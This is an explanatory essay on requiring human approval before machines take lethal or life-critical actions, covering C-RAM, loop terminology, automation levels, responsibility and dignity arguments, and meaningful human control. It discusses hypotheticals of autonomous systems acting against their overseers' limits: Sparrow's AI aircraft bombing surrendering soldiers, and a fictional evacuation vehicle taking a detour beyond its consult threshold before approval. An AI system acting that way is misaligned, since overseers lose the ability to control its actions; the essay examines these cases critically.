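# Human approval of lethal and life-critical machine decisions, and why operators insist on it

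## The human go-ahead and the decisions it covers

A human go-ahead is a person's approval of one particular action by a machine, without which the machine does not act. The question of requiring one arises wherever a machine can kill somebody or let somebody die by failing to act, as in air defence, drone warfare, aviation and patient care. Many people who use or command such machines say they would not use one that acts without approval. Yet guns that shoot down incoming shells with hardly any human involvement have protected troops for years. The refusal therefore needs testing as well as explaining, and the test has to start with exactly what a person approves and when.

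### One engagement, step by step

The US Army's Counter Rocket, Artillery and Mortar system (C-RAM) is a radar-directed gun that defends a base against attacks such as a mortar fired from outside the fence.

Once the crew has switched the system on, the radar detects an object in the air without anyone's approval. The system then has to identify the object as a mortar round rather than, say, a helicopter. A person with a screen and a little time can check and correct the label at this point. A wrong label that gets past this step will carry through all the later ones.

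The next step is selecting which object to shoot at, since several may be in the air at once. A person can make the choice or can veto objects on the machine's list.

The human go-ahead belongs at the decision to attack, which is separate from picking a target. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) obliges the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. The decision is comparatively easy when the target is a mortar round, because nobody is inside it, but it may be the hardest part of the sequence when the target is a truck on a road.

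Then the gun fires. The crew can abort by cutting the burst short, but they cannot call back rounds that have left the barrel. An operator may be able to steer a missile away in flight, but only if it has a radio link. Finally, somebody assesses whether the shell broke up, whether anything else was hit, and whether to fire again. This assessment comes too late to change the shot just fired, but it may be the best information anyone has for the next one.

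With a real C-RAM, most of this takes seconds. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes an operator who certifies the target in a small window before the weapon automatically fires hundreds of 20-millimetre rounds. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, also quotes, from a 2015 web page, a former operator who says the human "just presses the button" that authorises the weapon to track, target and destroy the projectile, at about the limit of how fast people can react. If this one man's account is right, a single press covers selection, decision and firing, and it is hard to say what the person judged while pressing.

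A sentry gun doesn't require anyone to press a button before each attack. Once a commander turns it on, it engages whatever moves in its area. Anews notes that the person who activates such a weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when or where. With a remotely operated drone, by contrast, a human operator may make every decision about targets and force.

Civilian machines go through much the same steps, usually to save someone. The decision at each step can be left to a person or automated.

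| Step | With a person | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A nurse takes a pulse | A bedside monitor follows the pulse all night |
| Identify | A radiologist reads a scan | A defibrillator classifies a heart rhythm |
| Select | A dispatcher picks the patient who gets the next ambulance | A collision-avoidance unit picks out the aircraft that threatens an airliner |
| Decide | A defibrillator charges, then waits for the rescuer to press a button | A fully automatic defibrillator warns bystanders and gives the shock |
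| Fire | A driver brakes | An airbag inflates, and nobody can call it back |
| Assess | A paramedic checks the patient after the shock | The defibrillator reads the rhythm again |

The two defibrillators in the "decide" row can read the heart in the same way, but only one needs a person to press a button before it delivers a shock. Most of the argument about weapons is about whether a person should have to give approval at the same point.

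### In, on and out of the loop

The usual vocabulary for this comes from control engineering. A 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which DiNapoli cites, sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. Arms campaigners later used three categories. Human Rights Watch's 2012 report *Losing Humanity* distinguished robots that deliver force only on a human command, robots whose operator can override them, and robots that need no human input.

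A human is *in the loop* when the system waits for a go-ahead before each critical action. A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself but a person watches and can stop it. A human is *out of the loop* when the system acts and nobody can approve or stop the action in time. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous even with a supervisor present, if the supervision was so limited that nobody effectively controlled the weapon.

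The arrangements differ in what happens if the operator does nothing, whether because of sleep, jamming or a second emergency on another screen. A weapon with an operator in the loop holds fire until the operator approves, while one with an operator on the loop can fire unless the operator stops it.

DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to drop the concept of the loop altogether, and two of his reasons are relevant here. The first is that where the loop begins and ends depends on which process is being described. With the same car and the same adaptive cruise control, a driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead. The second is that the term ignores the quality of the human's involvement. A soldier who presses "fire" every time a red light comes on, with no other information, counts as a human in the loop just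 as much as one who understands the target. DiNapoli takes the red-light example from the disarmament group Article 36.

Specifying the action is a fair answer to the complaint about boundaries, because asking who approved *this* shot limits the loop to that decision. But this leaves out the people who designed and tested the weapon, which DiNapoli also objects to. The complaint about quality can't be answered in terms of loops, so diplomats argue instead over "meaningful human control", a contested standard of how much knowledge, time and power a person must have over a weapon.

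Official categories divide weapons differently again. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets US policy, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. That edition dropped the word "human" before "operator", but Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it still defines an operator as a person. Autonomous weapons include those with a supervisor who can step in. In their 2013 comparison of the two vocabularies, Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC) matched "human on the loop" to that supervised subset. But *Warfare* (2026), a reference-work entry on lethal autonomous weapons, equates "on the loop" with "semi-autonomous", which has a different meaning in the US directive.

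Under the department's definition, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The machine may still find and track candidates, rank the selected targets, choose when to fire and home in. The operator therefore has to approve the target but not the moment of firing. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies as a specific group, but a particular model of tank does not. An officer who releases a weapon against every tank of one type in a valley has therefore not selected a target under this definition, even if the officer acted deliberately.

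*Warfare* classes the US Navy's Phalanx gun, the sentry gun and Israel's Iron Dome as out of the loop because humans are far less able than the machines to monitor and react. Yet C-RAM's gun is a land version of Phalanx, and DiNapoli describes its operator as certifying each target. The entry also concedes that "on" and "out of" the loop generally differ in degree, not kind. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, starts from the complaint that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A reader therefore learns little from a general's assurance that there is "a human in the loop", or a campaigner's claim that there is none, without also knowing which step the human handles and how many seconds it lasts.

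### Where consent turns into veto

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control the arms and sensors of underwater vehicles, gives a finer scale of automation with ten levels. Later researchers mostly word the levels as follows:

At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts, then informs the person. At level 8 it informs the person only on request, at level 9 only if it decides to, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

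At level 5 and below, a person must give the go-ahead. At level 6, the person can veto the action but does not have to approve it. Above level 6, the person can only be informed of it.

The scale's weakness here is that it treats a task as a single decision. An air-defence gun might detect targets at level 10, select them at level 6 and fire at level 5. Sheridan, with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, later split automation into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), so that each could have its own level. The scale also does not account for actions that take time. A gun at level 7 informs its crew of a burst after starting it, but a crew with a cut-off switch can still stop the burst.

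The lower levels also distinguish *decision support* from autonomy. A decision-support system recommends a target or a treatment and leaves the decision to a person, as at levels 2 to 4, while an autonomous system carries the decision out. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, describe decision support as changing the machine's job from executor to adviser, and give medical diagnosis software as an example. In practice, the distinction depends on whether the person has the time and information to disagree. If someone approves every recommendation from a targeting program within seconds, the program works much like a level 5 system with an inattentive approver.

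### Three ways to shut a person out

People who object to a machine that "locks them out" may mean any of three losses, and a machine can cause one without the others.

The operator may have no approval, so the system acts without waiting for a go-ahead. A C-RAM set to fire by itself would work this way, and a fully automatic defibrillator does. Or the operator may have no stop, so nothing can end the action once it has begun. This is often true of a "fire and forget" missile even though a person chose the target and pulled the trigger, so a weapon can meet the strictest demand for a go-ahead and still be impossible to stop a second later. Or the operator may have no override, meaning no way to replace the machine's action with a different one. Liu and Xu give the example of a diagnostic tool whose algorithm overrules the doctor's correction.

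A *locked-out design* in the full sense imposes all three, so its operator has no working means to approve, stop or override. An ordinary landmine, once armed, is about as pure an example as exists, though the Pentagon's directive does not apply to mines. A stop button does not count as a working means if it needs four seconds to take effect and the weapon needs only two to act.

A pilot who curses a computer for resisting the controls has lost the ability to override it. That pilot may never have wanted to approve each flap movement, so the anger is poor evidence that pilots demand a go-ahead.

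### Operators, trust and blame

Trust is a user's expectation that a system will perform as it should when something is at stake, while reliance is what the user does with the system. People often have one without the other, so neither refusal nor heavy use is enough to show whether they trust a system. A gun crew with an incoming shell four seconds away relies on the gun, whatever they think of it. A doctor may report great trust in a diagnostic program and still order a second test. Someone may also trust a machine but refuse to use it because a rule forbids it, or because they think a person should make that kind of decision no matter how well the machine makes it.

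"Operator" here means anyone who uses or supervises the system in the field, including soldiers, pilots and clinicians. They face different risks. A C-RAM crew may be killed if the gun fails to fire at an incoming shell. A drone operator may be far out of the enemy's reach but still have to answer for the strike. An airline pilot is aboard the plane and faces the same danger as the passengers. In medicine, the patient bears the harm, while the clinician may face a complaint or a lawsuit.

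Automation has tended to take work away from such people but leave them with the blame. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the result the "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system. DiNapoli's example is the US destroyer *John S. McCain*, which hit a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy charged the captain with homicide. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely, but nobody responsible for developing or deploying that system faced any known consequences.

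Fear of harm and fear of blame can lead people to want different things. Someone under fire has a reason to let the machine shoot without asking. A person who expects to answer for the result has a reason to want the power to approve, because they could prevent a mistake, but also a reason to avoid it, because a mistake they approved could be traced to them.

### Four questions for the evidence

A crew that leaves a real weapon switched off is stronger evidence that operators refuse to use weapons without a human go-ahead than a survey answer about an imagined one. To count as evidence, the refusal must also be due to the missing go-ahead rather than price, weight or a bad demonstration.

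Operators may insist on human approval because they doubt the machine, fear the blame, must obey a law, or believe that no machine should decide on a death. Of these reasons, only doubt about the machine weakens as the machine improves. DiNapoli cites a list by the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price of nine roles that a human in the loop can play. These include correcting errors, protecting the dignity of the people affected, carrying liability, slowing the process down and preserving somebody's job.

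To test whether denying people control over a machine reduces their trust in it, an experimenter would have to give two groups the same machine with the same error rate, and give control to only one group. Otherwise, lower trust may only reflect a worse machine. It would also help to remove the powers to approve, stop and override separately.

Testing whether human approval improves outcomes requires comparing results with approval to those of the same system acting alone. The comparison has to count both the wrong targets that operators caught and the shells that landed while they were still reading the screen.

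## Arguments for and against requiring a person to authorise lethal force

Some reasons for requiring human approval would still apply even if the machine never hit a wrong target, so comparing error rates cannot settle them. Others depend entirely on the machine's errors. Philosophers and lawyers have debated both kinds, often with weapons in mind that are far more autonomous than a gun defending a base.

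### Who answers for the killing

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft run by a sophisticated artificial intelligence. It bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made clear that they want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine had full knowledge of the situation and a reason for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge. Sparrow asks whom to charge here, and his argument runs:

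1. Fighting a war justly requires that somebody can fairly answer for the deaths in it.
2. When an autonomous weapon kills wrongly, the candidates are the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine.
3. The programmer cannot fairly answer for choices that a learning machine makes for itself, any more than parents can for children who have left home.
4. The officer cannot either, because the officer's orders influence what the machine does but do not determine it.
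5. The machine cannot answer, because punishment requires something that can suffer.
6. Using such a weapon is therefore unethical.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect. He says that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that relatives are owed an explanation of who was responsible and why the person was killed. He adds that, in practice, nobody can prosecute a war crime without identifying the culprit.

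Armed forces reject the fourth premise. A commander who orders long-range shelling knows that some shells may land off target, and answers for the deaths if they do. They see an autonomous weapon as one more weapon that can go astray. *Warfare* partly agrees, arguing that the person who activated the weapon is a better candidate for blame than the weapon itself, but it concedes that this can seem unfair when the machine does something unpredictable. Sparrow anticipated the comparison with artillery. He answers that autonomous weapons choose their own targets, so the officer may be punished for a choice that the officer did not make. He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that the adults who send them do not control them, but too immature to be blamed themselves.

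The machine in this argument forms and revises its own beliefs and values. Sparrow accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were much like other long-range weapons, and a C-RAM gun shooting at mortar rounds surely belongs with them. The commander's answer therefore works for weapons whose behaviour a commander can foresee, but it weakens as they become harder to predict. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a paper in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, goes further and denies that autonomous weapons are morally problematic in principle.

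Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, accept Sparrow's first premise but think he overlooked someone who could be held responsible: a person of sufficiently high standing who signs a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. This consent partly answers the complaint that blaming the officer is unfair. It does less for the relatives, who would know who was responsible but would get no reason for this particular death, because the person who signed had none.

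Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, also described a gap in legal responsibility to the UN Human Rights Council. A commander is criminally liable for a subordinate's crime only if the commander knew or should have known that it was coming and failed to prevent it, or failed to punish it afterwards. It is unclear whether a commander could understand a weapon's programming well enough to meet that test. Victims would have to sue the manufacturer themselves, from another country, and would often lack the money. Heyns lists possible remedies, none of which requires a person to approve individual shots: naming a responsible person in advance, fitting recorders and reviewing the footage of every lethal use, splitting responsibility among several parties, and relying more on the responsibility of states.

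Sparrow grants that requiring human approval for every shot would also avoid his dilemma in the short to medium term, and he reports that the manager of a US Army robotics programme was quick to promise such a rule. He doubts that it can last, because combat is becoming too fast for human decisions and the radio link between weapon and operator is an obvious target. Once one country fields weapons that need no approval, others also have a powerful incentive to follow.

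### Whether a machine may decide on a death

Suppose somebody closes the responsibility gap, and suppose too that the machine kills fewer civilians than any soldier would. Two of the best-known critics would still object. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, and Heyns both argue, with differences of emphasis, as follows:

1. A killing is legitimate only if whoever decides on it has considered the life at stake.
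2. A machine can sort people into categories, but it cannot weigh what a life is worth.
3. A killing that a machine decides on is therefore arbitrary, however accurate the machine.

Asaro argues for the first premise by analogy with the courts. Letting a computer hand down verdicts would destroy due process, he argues, even if the verdicts were good, because due process is the right to question a rule and appeal to another person's understanding. He sees military authority in the same way. It passes from the commander-in-chief down to the private, and a responsible human holds it at each level. A machine is not a responsible agent, so nobody can pass the authority to it.

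Heyns also argues that if it is wrong in principle for a machine to decide whom to kill, that overrides every other consideration, including how well the machine performs. The objection applies to killing enemy fighters as well as civilians. He thinks a person somewhere has to make the decision and feel the loss of each life. He says human soldiers are capable of depravity but sometimes show mercy that no rule requires, and that a machine built to meet the legal minimum would not.

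An obvious reply is that the dead gain nothing from being killed by a careless human. A gunner who fires at map coordinates has not weighed the lives of the people there, and may not even know anyone is there. In a later article, *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow claimed that autonomous weapons differ from accepted ones because they fail to convey respect for the enemy, or even convey disrespect. A response with the same main title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls that difference illusory. The dispute has continued, and in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, Sharkey (2018) names Birnbacher and Pop among the critics who object to basing the case on dignity.

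Asaro has an answer, because he requires a decision-maker with training, enough information, time to deliberate, and accountability for the result, and the careless human fails that test too. But if killing is legitimate only on those terms, much ordinary shelling and bombing is also illegitimate, and the absence of a human is no longer what makes autonomous weapons especially wrong. The dignity argument can persuade someone who already believes that a death can be wrong because of how somebody decided on it, but it has little to offer someone who considers only who died.

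### What the law of war requires of an attacker

Three rules of international humanitarian law matter most here. *Distinction* forbids attacks on civilians and attacks that do not discriminate between civilians and combatants. *Proportionality* requires the attacker to compare the expected civilian harm with the expected military advantage before attacking, and forbids the attack if the harm would be excessive. *Precautions* are the feasible steps an attacker must take, when choosing weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm.

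Distinction requires more than sorting civilians from fighters, because a civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting becomes a lawful target. Guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which Asaro summarises, sets three tests for direct participation. The act must be likely to cause enough harm, either to military operations or to protected people and objects. The harm must follow in one causal step. And the act must be meant to support one side against the other, which rules out self-defence, for example. Heyns gives the example of a weapon that must tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes. A sensor may identify the metal, but the third test depends on what the person is trying to do.

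Proportionality is harder still, since civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit. The value of a target also changes with the fighting: a bridge that enemy tanks will cross tonight may be worth little by Thursday. Lawyers define the standard by what a reasonable military commander would decide, in good faith and with common sense. So the argument for a person goes like this:

1. An attack is lawful only if the attacker has judged it proportionate.
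2. That judgement compares unlike things in changing circumstances, and its standard is a reasonable human commander.
3. No program can make such a judgement.
4. A person must therefore make it.

Asaro quotes a senior officer who described the duty in similar terms. Brian Burridge, a British air commander in the Iraq war, expected the last person in the chain to make a final, reasoned judgement of proportionality.

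Asaro supports the third premise with two arguments. The first is that computers do well at chess, which has fixed rules, but poorly at law, where the rules need interpretation. He wrote this in 2012, when he expected autonomous weapons to have "highly limited" powers of learning at best, and better software could prove him wrong. The second is that the law addresses people and requires them to deliberate, so a program that always reached the right answer would still not have done what the law requires. This argument doesn't depend on how good the software is, but it repeats the dignity argument, so someone unpersuaded by that argument has little reason to accept this one.

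The roboticist Ronald Arkin takes the opposite view, that machines could obey the law better than soldiers do. As Asaro describes it, he proposes translating the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's orders into constraints inside the weapon, where an "ethical governor" blocks any action they prohibit. The rest of the case is a comparison with soldiers, who may shoot at once to stay alive when they meet an unknown figure in a doorway. A machine has no life to protect, so it can move closer and fire only after somebody has fired at it. It also doesn't panic or take revenge. Heyns sets out these advantages fairly, along with the argument that an army might be *obliged* to use a machine that complied better with the law, much as some human rights groups have argued that an army with precision bombs should use them.

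A machine's decisions may also be easier to inspect than a person's. *Warfare* mentions research in which as many as 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would keep quiet about a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. This is a good argument for recording what weapons do, but a camera on a gun that a human fires would serve the same purpose.

Much of Arkin's case has the same weakness, because an army can have most of the benefits he describes and still require a person to approve the use of force, as long as there is time for approval and the radio link holds. As Asaro points out, remote operation already takes soldiers out of danger, which removes much of their fear. If software is better than a person at telling civilians from fighters, it can advise the person who decides. Even the governor could be fitted to a human-fired weapon, where it would block unlawful shots while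 the operator could still withhold lawful ones.

Whether a machine or a hurried human makes fewer unlawful attacks is a question of fact. Neither Arkin's critics nor his supporters had the evidence to answer it when they wrote. Asaro remarked that the machines in Arkin's claim did not yet exist, and nor did the measure for judging them.

### The person who will get the blame

Sparrow worries that nobody will be to blame. An operator has more reason to worry about the opposite.

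When a weapon system kills the wrong people, the operator is the easiest person to find and may be blamed. Blame is fair only if the operator could have prevented the deaths, so an operator who expects to be blamed has a reason to want the system to require their approval before it fires. Even operators who think the weapon is excellent and have no view about human dignity could refuse to work with it for this reason if they had no say in what it does.

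Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone shows why that expectation is realistic. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, but in a moral crumple zone the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The charge against DiNapoli's destroyer captain fits this description.

This argument supports putting a human in the loop if the human can really refuse, and counts against it otherwise. Asaro describes a poorly trained person who watches a stream of targets on a screen and has to verify each one and press a button to authorise the attack. Without time or information, he says, such a person may be "no better than an automaton". Others will think this person less responsible than a free decision-maker, but will still hold them accountable. Asaro blames the designers, and calls it unethical to build a system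 that makes such decisions likely.

Sparrow describes a similar case in air combat. A computer interprets radar data and shows a fighter pilot icons that mark each aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot decides to fire, but the icon was wrong. It is doubtful whether the pilot can fairly be blamed, so the responsibility gap reappears even though a person authorised the attack.

For an operator thinking only about blame, nominal approval is worse than having no part in the decision, because the operator will be on record as having approved the strike. That operator might reasonably prefer a fully autonomous weapon deployed on a general's signature to having six seconds to press an "approve" button. The wish to avoid unfair blame is therefore a reason to require human approval only if the operator also has time, information and the authority to refuse. Experimenters have separately measured how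 responsible people feel after pressing such a button.

### Handling a weapon like a dog

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, tries to settle the question of blame by changing the operator's job. Wood argues that people who work with opaque autonomous systems should be "handlers", like the soldiers who work with combat assault dogs. Nobody can know what a dog is thinking, and even a trained dog may disobey. Armies use dogs anyway because a handler who has trained with one has a sense of when it may misbehave. The handler is also clearly responsible for taking off the muzzle at the wrong moment.

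A weapon's handler would start work while the software was still being trained, learning what data it was trained on, watching it make mistakes, and trying to trick or break it. In the field, an officer could order the handler to use the system for a task, but the handler would have to judge whether the law allowed releasing it there, and halt the strike if it put too many civilians at risk. Afterwards the handler would help repair the system and have some say in any retraining. Wood values this familiarity above technical explanation, and compares it to a tank commander's feeling that something is wrong with the vehicle.

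Wood also separates several meanings of trust, following work by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman. People may trust a system because it is capable and reliable, which are matters of performance, or because it is ethical and sincere. A targeting system might hit enemy vehicles every time but take no account of the civilians beside them. Peacekeepers could distrust a lethal drone that an army unit in a conventional war trusts completely. An operator may therefore distrust a system without doubting its accuracy.

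The proposal responds to Sparrow by shifting the blame to a decision the handler did control, which is whether to release the weapon. Wood rejects the comparison with child soldiers because children in war are less predictable than any weapon an army could lawfully field. A dog has about the right amount of independence for the comparison.

Wood lists several limits to the comparison with dogs. One dog's mistake affects one place, while a flaw in networked software can appear in every weapon that runs it. A handler would also have to watch for quite different signs, because software goes wrong through programming errors, poisoned training data or enemy interference rather than fear or frenzy. Soldiers can also become too attached to machines. One bomb-disposal soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. A software update could also replace, overnight, the system that a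 handler had spent months getting to know.

The proposal depends on whether handlers can predict when opaque software will fail. Wood offers it as a sketch, with no experiment to show that they can, and admits that nobody can be sure how a system will behave in an unfamiliar environment. If handlers cannot predict failures, or are reprimanded for holding the weapon back, they are still crumple zones, blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

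### Which arguments require approval of every strike

A refusal to use any weapon that acts without a go-ahead needs an argument that covers every strike. Most of these don't.

| Argument | Does it require approval of every strike? | Earlier control that could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | No, if the weapon is predictable | A named commander releases it within known limits |
| Dignity | Yes, and with time to deliberate | None |
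| Legal judgement | Only where the scene may change before the attack | A commander assesses a small area for a short period |
| Better compliance (Arkin) | Only where approval prevents more violations than it causes | Tested constraints inside the weapon |
| The operator's fear of blame | No | Real authority to keep the weapon switched off |
| Humans as handlers | No | Joint training, and a decision on when to release |

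Asaro's wording is the strictest, requiring an informed human decision "in each and every use of force", though one decision could presumably cover several people in the same vehicle. Heyns observes that people will always remain in a "wider loop" because they set a weapon's goals and switch it on, but he still objects to machines choosing whom to kill. He also has little faith in a supervisor with an override, because a machine may decide in nanoseconds, using data the supervisor cannot see.

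The legal argument is the hardest to classify as for or against. Heyns thinks that some autonomous weapons could comply with the law in some settings, such as one that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield. He also reports a suggestion that commanders make the proportionality assessment beforehand and leave other tasks to the machine. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, likewise want to shift attention from controlling each action to the commander's intent, limits and orders. But an assessment goes out of date. A valley that was empty of civilians when a commander assessed it at dawn may have families on the road by noon. Earlier control is therefore a fair substitute for approval at the time of attack if the weapon operates for minutes in a small area, but a poor one if it operates for days across a whole district.

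These arguments apply only weakly to a gun that shoots down mortar rounds. Destroying a mortar round does not itself kill anyone, and although falling fragments or a misidentified aircraft could still lead to a death, a commander can assess those risks before switching the gun on. Even Asaro, who wants a ban, is willing to debate exemptions for anti-missile defences. It is therefore consistent for a soldier to let C-RAM, but not an armed drone, fire by itself.

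## Meaningful human control in the United Nations negotiations

A treaty needs a general rule on which weapons may fire without human approval, rather than a soldier's gun-by-gun decisions. Since 2013, most attempts to write one have relied on the phrase "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British disarmament group named after the treaty provision on legal reviews of new weapons, introduced the phrase that year and applied it to individual attacks. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude a soldier who has only minimal control over the weapon because he presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on. The phrase did not specify how much more a person has to contribute.

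In 2015, two American defence analysts, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, proposed what meaningful human control should require. Operators should make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, and know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to judge whether the attack is lawful. The weapon should be tested and the operators trained. A trained officer who launches a tested homing torpedo could meet these conditions before the torpedo has found a ship.

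Heather Roff and Richard Moyes came closer to requiring human approval in a 2016 briefing that Article 36 published for delegates in Geneva. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, interpret the briefing's test as deliberative judgement over each engagement, with time to intervene. By 2019 the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof was arguing that control is spread across the whole process of choosing and attacking targets rather than located at the moment of firing. "Meaningful human control" could therefore mean approving every engagement or planning carefully beforehand, and this ambiguity probably helped the phrase spread.

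Hepworth and colleagues report four features that most definitions of meaningful human control share. Operators must have training and clear information. They must also have a way to intervene and enough time to understand what is happening and act. The weapon must be predictable and reliable, and somebody must be accountable for it from design to retirement. A veto would satisfy the requirement for intervention, so these features require only a human on the loop.

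### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the standard theoretical account of meaningful human control in 2018. They set two conditions for people to control a system they are not steering.

The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts in its environment that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or the facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently to match. The *tracing* condition requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand both what the system can do and that others could rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

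Suppose an officer sends a loitering munition to destroy a radar truck because the radar threatens aircraft, and thinks the attack acceptable because the road is empty. The truck then pulls up beside a school bus. The munition satisfies the tracking condition if it breaks off the attack, even though nobody told it to stop, but not if it follows its program exactly and dives because the truck still matches its target profile.

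Now suppose the munition would always break off correctly, but the officer had half an hour's briefing and believes that it can hit only a vehicle marked in advance. The engineers know that it can hit other things, but they don't know that anyone will use it near a town. Tracing fails because nobody both understands the weapon and expects to answer for this use of it.

On this account, human approval is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. The munition can meet the conditions without an "approve" button. The soldier with the red light fails both conditions, because the soldier would press "fire" at the same moment even if a bus were in front of the target, and doesn't understand the system well enough to take responsibility for it.

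The account is hard to apply, though. Tracking depends on what a weapon would do in situations that have not arisen, and testers can only sample those. It also depends on whose reasons count as relevant. If a commander wants the truck destroyed regardless of the consequences and a legal adviser does not, a munition that tracks the commander's reasons would have to behave differently from one that tracks the adviser's.

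### Commanding a machine instead of controlling it

Hepworth and colleagues propose asking for "meaningful human command" instead of control, which they think is the wrong thing to ask for. Devitt introduced the term to this debate in 2023, drawing on medicine, where patients write directives about the treatment they would accept if they could no longer speak for themselves. Commanders would likewise specify in advance which actions a machine may take in which circumstances.

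Hepworth and colleagues start instead from mission command, the practice in which a commander sets the purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to do the job. Their reasons include jamming and the speed of combat, which also made Sparrow doubt that human approval could last. They also deny that autonomous weapons create a gap in responsibility, because a chain of human decisions always leads to the weapons' deployment. With this argument they identify people to blame, but they don't answer Sparrow's complaint that blaming those people may be unfair.

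Their illustration is a fictional evacuation. A commander orders an uncrewed ground vehicle to carry an unconscious soldier to surgery. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander chooses the partly covered one and orders the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if any deviation would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message, which fails to get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour when the vehicle is already partway round.

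For an ambulance this seems right, as nobody would want the soldier to die while the vehicle waited for a signal. But the vehicle crossed the limit at which it was supposed to consult, and received approval only afterwards. If the vehicle were a weapon and the limit were the edge of a village, the same behaviour would be alarming. Hepworth and colleagues also concede that mutual trust, a central principle of mission command, does not carry over to machines, because a machine cannot return a commander's trust. Armies let a lieutenant improvise partly because of that mutual trust, so the analogy is weakest when the machine departs from its orders.

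### A score, and whether it has a floor

Nayak and colleagues turn meaningful human control into a number. Their subject is autonomous cyber weapons, meaning software that a state releases to choose and attack computer systems without a person approving each attack. They score a weapon from 0 to 1 on how well the state understands it, can predict its targets, can override it, has time to intervene and can audit it afterwards. The total is a weighted sum:

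score = 0.25 × understand + 0.25 × predict + 0.30 × override + 0.10 × time + 0.10 × audit

A weapon scores 0 on override if nobody can abort its attack, and 1 if a designated operator can abort it at any moment. A weapon that scores 0 on override and full marks on everything else still totals 0.70. For an operator who rules out weapons whose attacks cannot be aborted, no total should make up for a 0 on override.

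Whether 0.70 is enough depends on the target:

required total = 0.70 × *p* + 0.30 × (1 − 1/*R*)

Here *p* is the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian, and *R* is the smallest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm, which Nayak and colleagues set at 15. The second term then comes to 0.28.

| Probability that the target is civilian | Required total | Weapon with no override, scoring 0.70 |
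|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.63 | Passes |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | Level with the requirement |
| 0.85 | 0.875 | Fails |
| 1.00 | 0.98 | Fails |

A weapon that nobody can stop would therefore pass on the total alone, even against a target as likely to be civilian as not. This is strange, because the law of war requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt.

Nayak and colleagues address the problem in a footnote. A system with perfect scores elsewhere and 0.60 for override would score 0.88 overall, just above the 0.875 threshold, so they also require a separate check on each part. Override must score at least about 0.93, and every other part must score at least *p*. The unstoppable weapon therefore always falls below the paper's minimum scores.

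The proposed treaty clause, however, omits the floor, which appears in a footnote that governments would not be signing. Under the clause, a state could escape responsibility for harm by showing that its weapon's *total* exceeded the requirement and that the weapon had acted outside its programmed limits.

Even a perfect score wouldn't mean that anyone had approved the system's actions. The paper's definition of an autonomous cyber weapon excludes systems in which a person authorises each action, so the score compares only systems that act without that authorisation.

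The results deserve less weight than the reasoning. Eleven real operations scored between 0.19 and 0.66, and an invented, well-supervised defensive system scored 0.91. But three separate runs of a large language model, using the same scoring guide, gave the invented system 0.80 to 0.82, below the 0.875 threshold. Nayak and colleagues call their weights illustrative and note that no court has adopted an *R* of 15. They also admit that cyber defences often have no override by design, because their value lies in their speed. C-RAM's designers faced much the same problem.

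### What the experts agreed to call an autonomous weapon

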